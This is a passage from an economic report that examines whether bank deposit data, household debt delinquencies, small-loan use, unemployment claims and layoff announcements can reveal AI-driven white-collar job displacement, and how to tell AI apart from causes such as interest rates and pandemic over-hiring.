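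The estimate depends heavily on this adjustment. Suppose accounts with a paycheck grew 4%, all customer accounts grew 3% and the population grew 0.5%. The bank outgrew the country by 2.5 points, and subtracting that leaves job growth of 1.5%. A half-point error in the adjustment would throw the estimate off by about 800,000 jobs nationally.

The count also covers accounts rather than people. If a couple's two salaries go into one joint account and one partner loses a job, the count stays the same because the account still receives a paycheck. Severance paid through the employer's payroll also hides a layoff until the payments end. Freelancers whose clients pay by transfer may never have been in the count.

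| Month | Bank's estimate of job growth over the year |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.2% |
| December 2025 | 0.6% |
| June 2026 | 1.7% |
| July 2026 | 2.0%, later 1.8% |
| August 2026 | 1.5% |

The bank also counts households that receive unemployment payments. That number was growing at about 10% a year in December 2025, according to Bank of America Institute, but in August 2026 it was almost unchanged from a year earlier. Both August readings point to a fairly healthy labor market.

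The official figures are weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* implies growth of about 0.6%, compared with the bank's 1.5%. The two periods end two months apart, but growth would have had to slow very abruptly to explain the gap, so the bank's estimate is probably too high. Its customers may be doing better than other workers.

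Revisions are another problem. Bank of America Institute first estimated July's growth at 2.0%, then revised it to 1.8% a month later. Applied to the whole country, the difference is about 300,000 jobs. The institute notes that it sometimes reclassifies past payments.

The interpretation of the same numbers can change. On September 3, Bank of America Institute wrote that the labor market had cooled in August. On September 9, it wrote in *Switching 9 to 5s* (2026) that momentum had picked up in August, citing the September 3 report.

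For total employment, the deposit count offers almost no lead time. Bank of America Institute published its August report on September 3, very close to the official release. Its June report, dated July 7, came out after the government's figure, since it includes the official June gain of 57,000 jobs. The count of households on unemployment payments lags because it is a three-month average. If the number of recipients suddenly rose 12% and stayed there, the published series would show a rise of 4% in the first month, 8% in the second and 12% in the third. The weekly claims data would show the rise within days.

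The bank has one measure designed to catch people who stop being paid, the "pay disruption rate". Among customers who had 12 months of regular pay, it counts those who then went three to six months without any. The laid-off clerk's deposits end on March 10, so she would enter this rate in June, about when she misses her first card payment, and leave it in September if she was still out of work. The rate had fallen for both men and women in the months before September, but a fall can mean either that people found jobs or that they have been without pay for more than six months.

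### Would deposits show AI displacement?

Bank of America thinks businesses' use of AI has not yet led to broad displacement of workers. Its reasons are that its customers are changing jobs more often and that industries that use AI heavily don't consistently have weaker demand for labor.

If AI made employers cautious, workers might stop changing jobs before any layoffs appeared, so a drop in job changes could in principle give early warning. In July 2026, however, the job-change rate was well above its 2025 level, and the typical raise from changing jobs reached 12.5%, the highest in more than three years.

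But the job-change rate rose most among customers with weekly paychecks. Weekly pay is most common in industries such as construction, hospitality, warehousing and parts of retail, where AI exposure is generally low. Salaried office workers are more likely to be paid every two weeks or twice a month, so the increase is weak evidence about office jobs such as claims clerk.

In August, after-tax pay grew 4.7% over the year for lower-income households and 3.5% for higher-income ones, reversing the earlier pattern. Weak demand for white-collar workers could explain this, but so could the tax changes in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the institute considers a possible cause. Some households may now have less tax withheld from their pay. Deposits alone can't separate the two explanations because they show only after-tax pay.

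To compare industries, the bank's analysts used government data instead of the bank's own deposit data. They compared AI use in 14 industries in June 2026 with the change since January in labor demand, measured as employment plus job openings. Labor demand fell 1.9% in the information industry, which had the highest AI use (42.1%), and 1.1% in finance and insurance. It grew 1.2% in professional and technical services, where AI use was 37.7%. The largest fall, 2.1%, was in hotels and restaurants, which had the lowest AI use.

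Across all 14 industries, the correlation between AI use and the change in labor demand is only about −0.2. Without hotels and restaurants it is about −0.56, which would just pass the usual 5% significance test. Excluding an industry after seeing the results can easily produce false patterns, so the stronger correlation is not evidence of displacement. But it makes the bank's conclusion look less solid, because the absence of a clear relationship depends on one industry whose decline probably had little to do with AI.

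Deposit data also miss the slower hiring of young people into exposed jobs, which is where the payroll evidence is strongest. The pay disruption rate requires 12 months of earlier pay, and the job-change rate covers only people with employment income, so a graduate who never gets a first job appears in neither. The institute's finding that Gen Z's job-change rate was growing faster than any other generation's is therefore compatible with a collapse in first jobs.

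Banks could publish more detailed indicators from the records they already have. A bank that can identify a change of employer can usually identify the employer, and so the industry. Bank of America could publish separate pay disruption rates for customers whose last paycheck came from an insurer, a software firm or a restaurant. The data would still lack occupations, so only pay would distinguish a clerk from an actuary at the same insurer.

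### Rising delinquency without job losses

In the third quarter of 2026, 5% of US household debt was at some stage of delinquency, up 0.3 percentage points from the second quarter, according to Derby. That was about the same as before the pandemic. More mortgages and auto loans became newly late, while a smaller share of card and student loan balances became seriously late. Card balances reached a record $1.29 trillion, according to Bragg (2026) in *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living*.

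Credit bureau records of card balances are a weak measure of financial distress. Bureaus generally record the balance on a customer's statement, even if the customer pays it off in full a few weeks later. Higher prices, more cards and larger credit limits also raise total balances.

#### Old debts that stay on the books

The widely quoted share of credit card balances at least 90 days late rose from 7.6% in the third quarter of 2022 to 12.8% in the first quarter of 2026, for a reason unrelated to household income. The title of EMARKETER's *Credit card delinquencies are at levels not seen since the Great Recession* is typical of the alarm this caused. But the rate of new serious delinquencies had been roughly flat for almost two years.

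Liberty Street Economics traced the difference to "charged-off" debts, which lenders have stopped counting as assets, usually after 120 to 180 days. Borrowers still owe the money, and lenders can keep reporting it to credit bureaus. Between 2004 and 2012, lenders were still reporting about 40% of charged-off debt a year later. By 2024 the share was 80%.

Suppose lenders charge off $100 of debt every year, and a fixed share of the charged-off debt on credit reports stays there each following year. If 40% stays, the total settles at 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $167. If 80% stays, it settles at 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or $500, so the total triples even though the number of people who stop paying hasn't changed. When the New York Fed's economists removed charged-off debt, the upward trend disappeared and all their measures were stable after 2024.

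The rate of new delinquencies is therefore the better measure for detecting AI displacement, even with its four-quarter smoothing. *Is Household Financial Health Improving?* (Bhutta and Zeballos Doubinko, 2026) avoids most of the problem in another way, by measuring the share of borrowers with at least one loan 60 or more days late and leaving out severely delinquent accounts. Its 60-day threshold also detects late loans a month sooner than a 90-day one.

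#### Looser lending

Lenders' past decisions also affect today's delinquencies. *A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income* (Lee, Mangrum and colleagues, 2026) groups card borrowers by the average income of their ZIP code. Early in the pandemic, the share of new cards going to borrowers in the poorest quarter of neighborhoods rose by nearly 2 percentage points, and their share of new credit limits rose by a similar amount. The median credit score at issue fell from 699 in 2017–19 to 688 in 2020–22, according to EconoTimes' *New York Fed links wider credit card distress gap to pandemic lending* (2026).

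The 11-point fall probably understates how much lenders relaxed their standards, because pandemic relief was raising everyone's scores at the time. Many of these cards became seriously delinquent in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT came out. Charting card delinquency beside AI adoption would therefore look persuasive, but it would be almost no evidence that AI caused the delinquencies.

This is partly a composition effect. If 2% of strong borrowers and 10% of weak borrowers fall behind each year, and the weak borrowers' share of accounts rises from 20% to 30%, the overall rate goes from 3.6% to 4.4% even though neither group's rate has changed. The researchers still attribute most of the swing in delinquency to economic conditions, including higher prices, higher borrowing costs and the end of pandemic support.

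Tighter lending standards could also hide displacement. If card issuers expected white-collar layoffs and cut credit limits or approved fewer applicants, fewer people would have debts to fall behind on. Delinquency could fall a year later while unemployment rose.

#### Student loans

Student loans have distorted the total more than any other kind of debt. The government paused payments during the pandemic, and missed payments didn't appear on credit reports again until after the pause and a further grace period had ended. In the last quarter of 2025, student loans were becoming seriously delinquent at an annual rate of 16.2%, up from 0.7% a year earlier, according to KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025*. The return of missed payments to credit reports could have caused this increase without any job losses.

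By the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student debt was more than 90 days late. The New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) puts student debt at $1.65 trillion, so about $180 billion was seriously late. Total household debt was $19.1 trillion, of which 5%, or about $955 billion, was late. Student loans are under a tenth of household debt, but seriously late student loans are nearly a fifth of all late debt. Some borrowers have also yet to resume payments. In March, a New York Fed (2026) presentation estimated that 7 million were still in forbearance under a repayment plan called SAVE.

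The return of student loan payments is an unusually bad confounder for studying AI, because workers in exposed jobs are more likely to have student debt. The payments would strain their finances more than those of unexposed workers, and the difference would look like an effect of AI. Leaving student loans out of the delinquency measure helps only partly, since a borrower who resumes paying $400 a month on a student loan has $400 less for the credit card bill.

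### Payday loans, wage advances and buy-now-pay-later

Small loans seem promising as a fast signal because people take them within days of running short of cash. A payday loan is due on the borrower's next payday. A common fee is $15 per $100, which for a two-week loan is an annual rate of about 390%. Wage-advance apps pay out part of a worker's wages early for a fee or tip. Buy-now-pay-later firms split a purchase into installments, often four over six weeks.

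Payday loans and wage advances may be misleading signs of job loss. Payday lenders usually want proof of income, and most wage-advance apps look for regular pay deposits, so someone who has just lost a job may not qualify for either. Someone whose hours have been cut can still qualify. A wave of layoffs could therefore reduce this kind of borrowing, while a rise might reflect shorter hours, higher rents or a new advertising campaign.

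The growth of these products adds a lot of noise. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2024 that the number of employer-linked paycheck advances grew by more than 90% between 2021 and 2022, when unemployment was close to its lowest in fifty years. Buy-now-pay-later use also rose, from 10% of adults in 2021 to 15% in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's household survey. Many of these loans don't appear on credit reports, so they are largely missing from the New York Fed's data. If lenders begin to report them routinely, debt and delinquency will appear to rise.

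#### Who takes small loans

People who take payday loans have usually been in difficulty for a long time. Ronald Mann, a law professor at Columbia, linked payday borrowers to their credit records in *Do Defaults on Payday Loans Matter?* (2015). He found that the credit scores of people who defaulted had been falling unusually fast for at least two years before the year of the default, and concluded that the default could not have caused their distress.

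A payday default is therefore a late warning, coming two years after the borrower's credit score would have shown trouble. The delay also suggests that most payday defaults follow a long decline rather than one sudden shock, such as a layoff from a well-paid office job.

In *Payday Loan Choices and Consequences* (2015), Neil Bhutta, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and his coauthors Paige Marta Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman reached a similar view of applicants. They matched a large payday lender's records with national credit files and found that applicants had severe, longstanding credit problems and little access to ordinary credit when they applied. Getting the loan had almost no effect on their later credit scores.

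The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in *Payday Lending in America* (2012) that 12 million adults a year used payday loans. Of these borrowers, 69% first borrowed for a recurring expense such as rent or utilities, and 16% for an unexpected one. People without a four-year degree and people earning under $40,000 were more likely to borrow.

AI-exposed workers are better paid than payday borrowers and more likely to have degrees. They also tend to have credit cards, savings and retirement accounts, which they would probably use before taking out a payday loan.

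The Federal Reserve also asks adults in its survey how they would pay an unexpected $400 bill. Most would use cash or its equivalent. The rest are far more likely to carry a card balance or borrow from friends or family than to use a payday loan, deposit advance or overdraft, which only about 2% of adults have tended to choose. If 100,000 exposed workers lost their jobs and 2% took payday loans, the 2,000 new borrowers would add less than 0.02% to Pew's 12 million, an increase no lender would notice.

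#### Freelancers and payday apps

Press reports in 2026 have linked freelancers who lost work to AI with payday apps. The link is plausible because freelancers usually have neither severance nor unemployment benefits. Among workers exposed to AI, they are also the most likely to resemble the usual users of small loans, because their income is irregular and banks may be reluctant to lend to them.

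Individual stories can show that some people borrow after losing work to AI, but not how often. Suppose a loan app has a million borrowers, 100,000 of them freelancers, and a fifth of those freelancers lose a client each year. A reporter could find 20,000 people who lost work and borrowed, and many would sincerely blame AI. As many might have done the same in 2019 and blamed something else. The studies of freelance platforms support the claim that AI has reduced freelancers' contracts, but nobody appears to have measured how much those losses lead to borrowing.

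Lending apps could test whether freelancers borrow more when their income falls. Many connect to a user's bank account, so they can see payments from marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr as well as their own loans. An app could take users whose marketplace income fell by half and check whether they borrowed more over the next three months than users whose income held steady. It could then ask its freelancers what kind of work they do and compare translators with, say, video editors. This would be a small project for a company that already has the data, and it would be more informative than interviews.

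### Signals that would suit better-paid workers

A more useful debt indicator would track people who had been managing well. If most defaulters' credit scores fall for two years before they default, as Mann's result suggests, a rise in defaults among people whose scores had been high and steady would point to sudden losses of income. Illness and divorce also cause sudden losses, but their frequency probably changes slowly, so they would be unlikely to explain a sharp rise. A recession, however, would produce the same pattern as AI.

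When borrowers with high credit scores switch from paying their cards in full to paying only the minimum, the change could be visible within one or two billing cycles, as in the clerk's case. The Philadelphia Fed already publishes the share of large banks' card accounts that make only the minimum payment, but the figures are quarterly and not broken down by occupation. Many customers also pay the minimum for reasons other than financial trouble, such as a 0% promotional rate.

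Vanguard, which manages workplace retirement plans, reported that 4.8% of participants took a hardship withdrawal in 2024, up from 3.6% in 2023. This looks like financial stress reaching people with savings, but Congress had recently made withdrawals easier. Hardship withdrawals also exclude laid-off workers, because they are taken by people still working for the employer that runs the plan. Workers who have left can simply cash out their accounts. A better indicator would be the share of departing employees who cash out instead of leaving the money invested or moving it to another plan, excluding very small accounts, which people often cash out when they change jobs.

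**Early mortgage arrears.** Most people protect their home for as long as they can, so a missed mortgage payment comes late in a household's financial trouble, but it is still strong evidence of lost income. *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) attributed 70% of defaults among borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth solely to bad events such as lost income, and only 6% solely to negative equity. Mortgage borrowers also resemble exposed workers more closely than payday borrowers do. Most of the mortgages issued recently went to people with credit scores above 760, and almost none to people below 620 (McBride, *Q3 NY Fed Report*, 2026). Payments 30 days late would show trouble two months before the 90-day figure.

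So far, the pattern of mortgage delinquencies doesn't fit an AI explanation. MNI's *Lower Income US Borrowers See Rise In Delinquencies* reports that the 90-day rate in the lowest-income ZIP codes rose from 0.5% in 2021 to 3.0% at the end of 2025, while the rate in the highest-income ZIP codes stayed low by historical standards. The New York Fed also found that delinquencies were concentrated where home prices were falling. If AI were already pushing many professionals into arrears, delinquencies should have risen in richer areas too.

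Stress on mortgages and credit cards may be spreading beyond the lowest-income borrowers, according to *Americans With Higher Incomes Are Starting to Fall Behind on Payments* (Moise, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Stress could still be concentrated in poorer ZIP codes, since some borrowers with higher incomes live there. Interest rates, insurance costs and student loans could each explain this shift as easily as AI could.

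No published study appears to have linked credit distress to AI exposure. The main obstacle is that credit records generally don't include a reliable occupation, and payroll records don't include debts. The New York Fed uses neighborhoods as a substitute for income, and researchers could do the same for occupation by comparing new delinquencies in ZIP codes with many exposed workers to those in ZIP codes with few.

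The effect would be small, though. Suppose exposed workers make up 30% of mortgage borrowers in one ZIP code and 15% in another, and their rate of serious arrears doubles from 1% to 2%. The overall rate would rise by 0.3 percentage points in the first area and 0.15 in the second, a gap of 0.15 points. The 90-day rate in the poorest ZIP codes has already risen by 2.5 points for other reasons, so a researcher would need to match areas very closely on income, home prices and student debt to detect that gap. A bank that holds both the mortgages and the pay deposits of the same customers could instead check directly whether those who lost a salary from a heavily exposed industry fell behind more often.

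## How can a signal be traced to AI?

No fast indicator can show by itself that AI caused a job loss. Analysts have to rule out other causes, several of which affected AI-exposed white-collar occupations in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The biggest problem for an AI explanation is that unemployment claims in exposed occupations started rising months before its release.

### Other causes that hit the same jobs

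In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (revised October 2026), Morgan Frank and colleagues discuss causes of the decline other than AI. One is the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022 and became the steepest in four decades. Higher rates hurt software firms and startups more than most because their investors are paying for profits that may be years away. At 1% interest, $100 due in ten years is worth about $91 today, and at 5% it is worth about $61. These firms employ many programmers and analysts, whose jobs are also highly exposed to AI, so job losses caused by higher rates can look like effects of AI.

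Many technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic. Job adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A company that hired 1,300 staff when it needed 1,000 could shrink for two years without using any AI.

Remote work overlaps with AI exposure because both are most common in jobs done on a computer. Remote work may hurt junior workers most, since they learn from colleagues sitting nearby. It also makes offshoring easier. Once an insurer's claims clerks work from home, the insurer may realize that clerks in Manila could do the same work for less.

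A growing supply of graduates can raise unemployment among young people even if employers hire as many as before. But it can't easily explain the fall in payroll employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, because more applicants would normally lead to lower pay and more hiring.

US tax rules also changed in 2022, requiring firms to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' pay, over five years. Suppose a startup had $10 million in revenue and spent it all on developers. It would previously have had no taxable profit, but under the new rule it could deduct only about $1 million in the first year, leaving about $9 million to be taxed. Frank and colleagues call the rule's effect on jobs a hypothesis because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of it. Congress restored the immediate deduction in 2025, so software hiring should have recovered somewhat if the rule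 was a major cause of its decline.

### Unemployment claims turned before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues used monthly reports from state unemployment insurance agencies, which record the last occupation of people claiming benefits. The data cover 22 broad occupational groups in every state from January 2015 to October 2025. For each group, the researchers calculated an "unemployment risk":

$$\text{risk} = \frac{4C}{4C + E}$$

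$C$ is the number of people claiming in one week of the month and $E$ is the number employed. If a state has 100,000 employed office workers and 800 former office workers claiming, the risk is 3,200 ÷ 103,200, or 3.1%. Multiplying $C$ by four is meant to convert a weekly count into a monthly one. But most people who claim one week also claim the next, so the formula counts many of them several times, and the result works better as an index than as a probability.

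| Occupational group | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Arts, entertainment and media | 5.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Legal | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Office and administrative | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Business and financial | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Construction | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Risk in computer occupations was 87% higher in 2023–25 than in 2022, compared with 5% higher in construction. But 2022 was an unusually good year. Measured against 2015–19, risk in computer occupations rose 19%, and only the computer, legal, and arts and media groups, out of 22, ended above their earlier average. These groups include programmers, paralegals, writers and designers. They are roughly the groups we would expect if AI were the cause, so the levels fit an AI explanation better than the timing does.

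The paper's main argument rests on timing. Exposed workers normally have a much lower risk than unexposed ones, but this advantage shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25. Risk in the most exposed groups rose from a low in early 2022, then flattened in the quarters after ChatGPT's release, when AI use was spreading. The pattern also holds with other exposure scores, including one built from Claude usage. In a few states, including California and Washington, risk in computer occupations rose after the release, and the paper acknowledges that timing can't rule out AI as a cause there.

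A statistical search for sudden changes placed a break in April 2022 in all five exposure groups. This date is less precise than it looks because the procedure required at least 12 months between breaks. In the two most exposed groups, the last four breaks are exactly 12 months apart, in April of 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. A break in April 2022 also ruled out one in November 2022. The monthly series are better evidence that the rise began early.

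### What happens when interest rates enter the model

Frank and colleagues then asked whether exposed jobs did worse after ChatGPT once interest rates were allowed to affect them differently. In simplified form, their model is

$$\log_{10}(\text{risk}) = \dots + a\,E + b\,(E \times \text{Post}) + c\,(E \times \text{Rate})$$

where $E$ is exposure, Post is 1 from December 2022 onward, and Rate is the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Without the last term, $b$ is 0.261. That is a large effect, because $10^{0.261}$ is about 1.8, so risk in a fully exposed group would have risen 80% relative to an unexposed one. With the last term and a further one for rates after ChatGPT, $b$ becomes −0.110 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The terms for exposure after ChatGPT then explain almost none of the variation in risk.

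In a simpler version of the model, without post-ChatGPT terms, a fully exposed group has a 66% lower risk than an unexposed one when interest rates are zero, but only a 19% lower risk when they are 5%. Higher rates could therefore account for most of the advantage that exposed groups have lost.

The model can't show that interest rates caused the rise in claims. Before ChatGPT came out, the policy rate had been above 3% in only two months, so nearly every month with high rates is also a month with ChatGPT. As Frank and colleagues acknowledge, a regression can barely separate the two effects. Their result shows that AI isn't needed to explain the rise, but it is weaker evidence that interest rates caused it. A better test would use the period of falling rates that began in September 2024. Under the simpler model, a cut from 5% to 4% should raise the exposed group's advantage from 19% to 32%.

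### Replies to the claims evidence

With only 22 occupational groups, displacement in a single occupation can go unnoticed. Suppose customer service representatives account for 15% of the claims from office and administrative workers. If their claims doubled because of AI, that would add only 15% to the group's total, and a drop in secretaries' claims could offset the increase.

Claims also miss people who never got a first job, and payroll evidence suggests that they are hurt most. Frank and colleagues tried to include them by using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of new hires in the most exposed jobs with its share of all new hires. If a class makes up 10% of all new hires but 9% of those in exposed jobs, it is 10% under-represented. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were already under-represented in these jobs before ChatGPT. They were also under-represented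 in well-paid jobs, and the pattern was, if anything, clearer by salary than by exposure. This suggests a generally weak market for graduates.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but only up to December 2024, when the profile data end. Recent classes were also followed for less time, which created a false result. Graduates of 2023 who took exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, but the difference disappeared once the researchers gave every class the same 12 months to find work.

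The claims data end in October 2025, so they can't rule out displacement since then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the payroll gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. They also report that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and that government administrative data show similar raw patterns by age and industry.

A single cut in hiring keeps shrinking the youngest group for about four years as workers age out of it. High interest rates could therefore produce an employment gap that widens long after rates peak, so the continued widening does not settle whether AI is the cause. Hiring rates would be a better test than headcounts, because if the gap in hiring between exposed and unexposed jobs is still growing, something is still discouraging employers from hiring young workers.

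Microsoft, which sells AI products, helped fund the claims study through its AI Economy Institute, and one of the researchers works for Revelio, which supplied the profiles. The claims records are public, though, so outsiders can check the most important result.

### Why ChatGPT's release is a poor start date

ChatGPT suddenly made the public aware of language models, but the models were already improving and have improved faster since. According to research that Frank and colleagues cite, the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. These rates amount to increases of about 3.3-fold and 16-fold a year, respectively.

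A study with a single "after" period averages the effects of the chatbots of early 2023 with those of the agents of 2026. Suppose AI had no effect on employment in 2023 or 2024, then lowered it by 3% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. The average decline would be 3%, a third of the 2026 decline. The same design can also overstate AI's effect, because it attributes to AI any decline that was already under way.

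Employers may also act on what they expect AI to do. An insurer that thinks software will handle most claims by 2028 has a reason to stop training clerks now. The evidence that employers act this way is mixed. In an experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but they didn't change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training.

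Expectations are also unlikely to explain why claims changed direction in early 2022, when few employers were thinking about chatbots. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot became publicly available that June, but it could hardly have affected office, engineering and legal workers, whose risk rose at about the same time.

### Better comparisons

The most direct alternative is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this promising but list several problems. Firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, and firms may adjust hiring before they adopt. One firm's adoption can also change employment at another. For example, suppose two insurers each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows to 110 by winning customers from the other, which shrinks to 80. The comparison would suggest that AI raised employment by 30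 people, although the two firms together lost 10 jobs. This could partly explain why Ramp's heaviest AI spenders grew faster than other firms.

Firms that adopt AI may have been changing before they adopted it. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at adopting firms starting in 2023, but Frank and colleagues point out that in that study's overall figures, junior employment had stopped keeping pace with senior employment by mid-2022.

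Another approach is to date AI's arrival separately for each kind of work, as the first Upwork study did with its two launch dates, since a general slump is unlikely to match several dates. Choosing the dates is difficult. Models now improve so often that there may be no quiet period before a release to use as a baseline, and a researcher who has already seen the job figures can nearly always find a release shortly before a decline. Setting the dates from published capability tests before looking at employment would remove the temptation to choose dates that fit the job figures.

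Comparing occupations where AI automates work with those where it assists workers is a fairly good way to rule out interest rates as the cause, because there is no obvious reason for higher rates to hit automated occupations harder. The comparison is less useful for ruling out offshoring. Work that a firm can describe precisely and check easily suits both software and a contractor abroad, so AI and offshoring would reduce the same jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their results broadly hold after accounting for outsourcing, which helps, though outsourcing is hard to measure by occupation.

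Researchers can also use staggered adoption, in which firms start using AI at different times. Comparing new adopters with firms that adopted earlier and are still losing jobs can mislead, however. Suppose one insurer adopted AI in 2024 and is still shedding 4% of its jobs a year, while another adopts in 2025 and loses 2% that year. Comparing the two would suggest that AI raised the second insurer's job growth by 2 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing new adopters only with firms that haven't yet adopted, but such firms become scarcer and more unusual as AI spreads.

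### What employers say about layoffs

Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, has counted these announcements since 2023. In November 2026, US employers announced 75,321 job cuts for all reasons, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures. Cuts attributed to AI totaled 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts. The total was 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

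| Month | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The May figures come from CME Group (2026). May and November together account for 42% of the year's AI total, so the series probably depends on a few large announcements. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their most since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states. Many of those jobs may exist for years, and CME Group warns that the series doesn't separate near-term cuts from later ones.

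The AI count is also small. It averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, while US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month.

Critics accuse firms of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway because of over-hiring or poor results. An executive may prefer to tell investors that the company is modernizing than that sales are weak. The Challenger figures don't rule this out. Excluding government, where cuts fell steeply from 2025 levels, announced cuts for other reasons dropped by nearly 300,000 while AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000. Employers relabeling some of their ordinary cuts could produce the same pattern.

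The count can also be too low. A firm that stops hiring juniors has no layoffs to announce, and some employers would rather blame the economy than admit to replacing people with software. A wider mix of firms now cites AI, which is modest evidence that it is more than a fashionable excuse in the technology industry. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told The Hill that consumer goods makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how they work (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reprints the story). Such plans are easier to check than a one-line reason for layoffs. If an insurer says that software will process routine claims, an analyst can later see whether it advertises for claims clerks again.

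Legally required layoff notices take longer to draft, but employers have less room to slant them. Federal law generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If an insurer planned to lay off 500 clerks at one site on March 15, 2027, it would have to notify the state by January 14, well before any clerk could claim unemployment benefits. These notices often list job titles, which the weekly total of unemployment claims does not include, but they usually give no detailed reason and leave out small layoffs and hiring freezes.

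New York added a question about automation to its layoff notice form in 2025. Press reports in the following months found no employer that had ticked the box, while Challenger counted tens of thousands of job cuts attributed to AI nationally. Exaggeration in press releases probably explains some of the difference. Caution may explain some too, since company lawyers have little reason to volunteer a cause that could bring bad publicity or new regulation. The answers would be more informative if the form asked which tasks the software had taken over.

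### The missing white-collar jobs

Another way to look for displacement is to extend a past employment trend and measure how far current employment falls below it. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report about 31.9 million actual jobs, compared with 33.4 million on that trend.

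White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That contrast is hard to explain with a general slump. White-collar employment is about 1.5 million below its trend, but 800,000 of that gap is expected growth that didn't happen, rather than lost jobs.

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the trend. The shortfall is 4.5% of the projected total and has built up over nearly seven years. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than before the pandemic anyway, there is no shortfall. Retirements and slower population growth could account for part of that slowdown. A researcher could test the method by extending an earlier trend, such as the one from 1992 to 2006, to 2013. The test would show a large shortfall after the 2008 financial crisis that AI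 did not cause.

The report's researchers say the missing workers were never hired, which fits the payroll evidence. A shortfall in total employment can't show this, because layoffs would produce the same shortfall. The researchers also caution that interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may have contributed.

Their figures on job adverts are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed in the wider economy. If 40% of adverts are normally entry-level, that is a fall to between 37% and 39%. But the average includes the 2021–2022 hiring boom, so some of the fall could be a return to normal.

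### Patterns that would favor AI

Each rival cause makes predictions that differ from AI's somewhere in the data.

| Rival cause | What it predicts | What would favor AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Hiring in exposed jobs recovers after rates fall, first at firms that rely on outside funding | Hiring stays low, even at firms with plenty of cash |
| End of over-hiring | Losses are largest at firms that grew fastest in 2020–21 and stop near their old staffing levels | Firms that never over-hired also cut, and staffing falls below its old level |
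| Remote work | Juniors lose ground mainly in remote jobs | Juniors also lose ground in exposed jobs that people do in an office |
| Offshoring | Demand for the same work rises abroad | Overseas contractors lose that work too |
| More graduates | Pay falls and employment rises | Employment falls, including among young workers without degrees |
| Tax on developers | Software jobs recover after the 2025 change | Translators and customer service staff also lose work |

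Different sources can test different explanations. Payroll records can show hiring after rate cuts, and the Revelio profiles could identify which firms over-hired. Freelance platforms offer an unusually good test of offshoring because they already sell work across borders. If American firms were only moving writing and translation abroad, overseas freelancers should have gained contracts.

Comparing output with employment would help to separate AI from weak demand. When high interest rates hurt an insurer's business, it sells fewer policies, handles fewer claims and needs fewer clerks. If AI is doing the clerks' work, the number of claims stays steady while the number of clerks falls. Offshoring and the reversal of earlier over-hiring can produce the same pattern, so an analyst would also want to know where the remaining work is done and how many clerks the insurer employed in 2019. The strongest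 case for AI would be an insurer that handles as many claims as it did in 2019 with far fewer clerks, at home or abroad, and that began to cut hiring only after it started using AI software for the work.

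## How should the signals be combined into a warning?

A useful warning would combine a few sources that go wrong for different reasons. Requiring the sources to agree removes many false alarms, but nobody can yet say how many real cases it would miss, because there is no past wave of AI-driven displacement to test it on. A weak alarm would trigger only cheap responses, such as an extra survey.

### Why most alarms would be false

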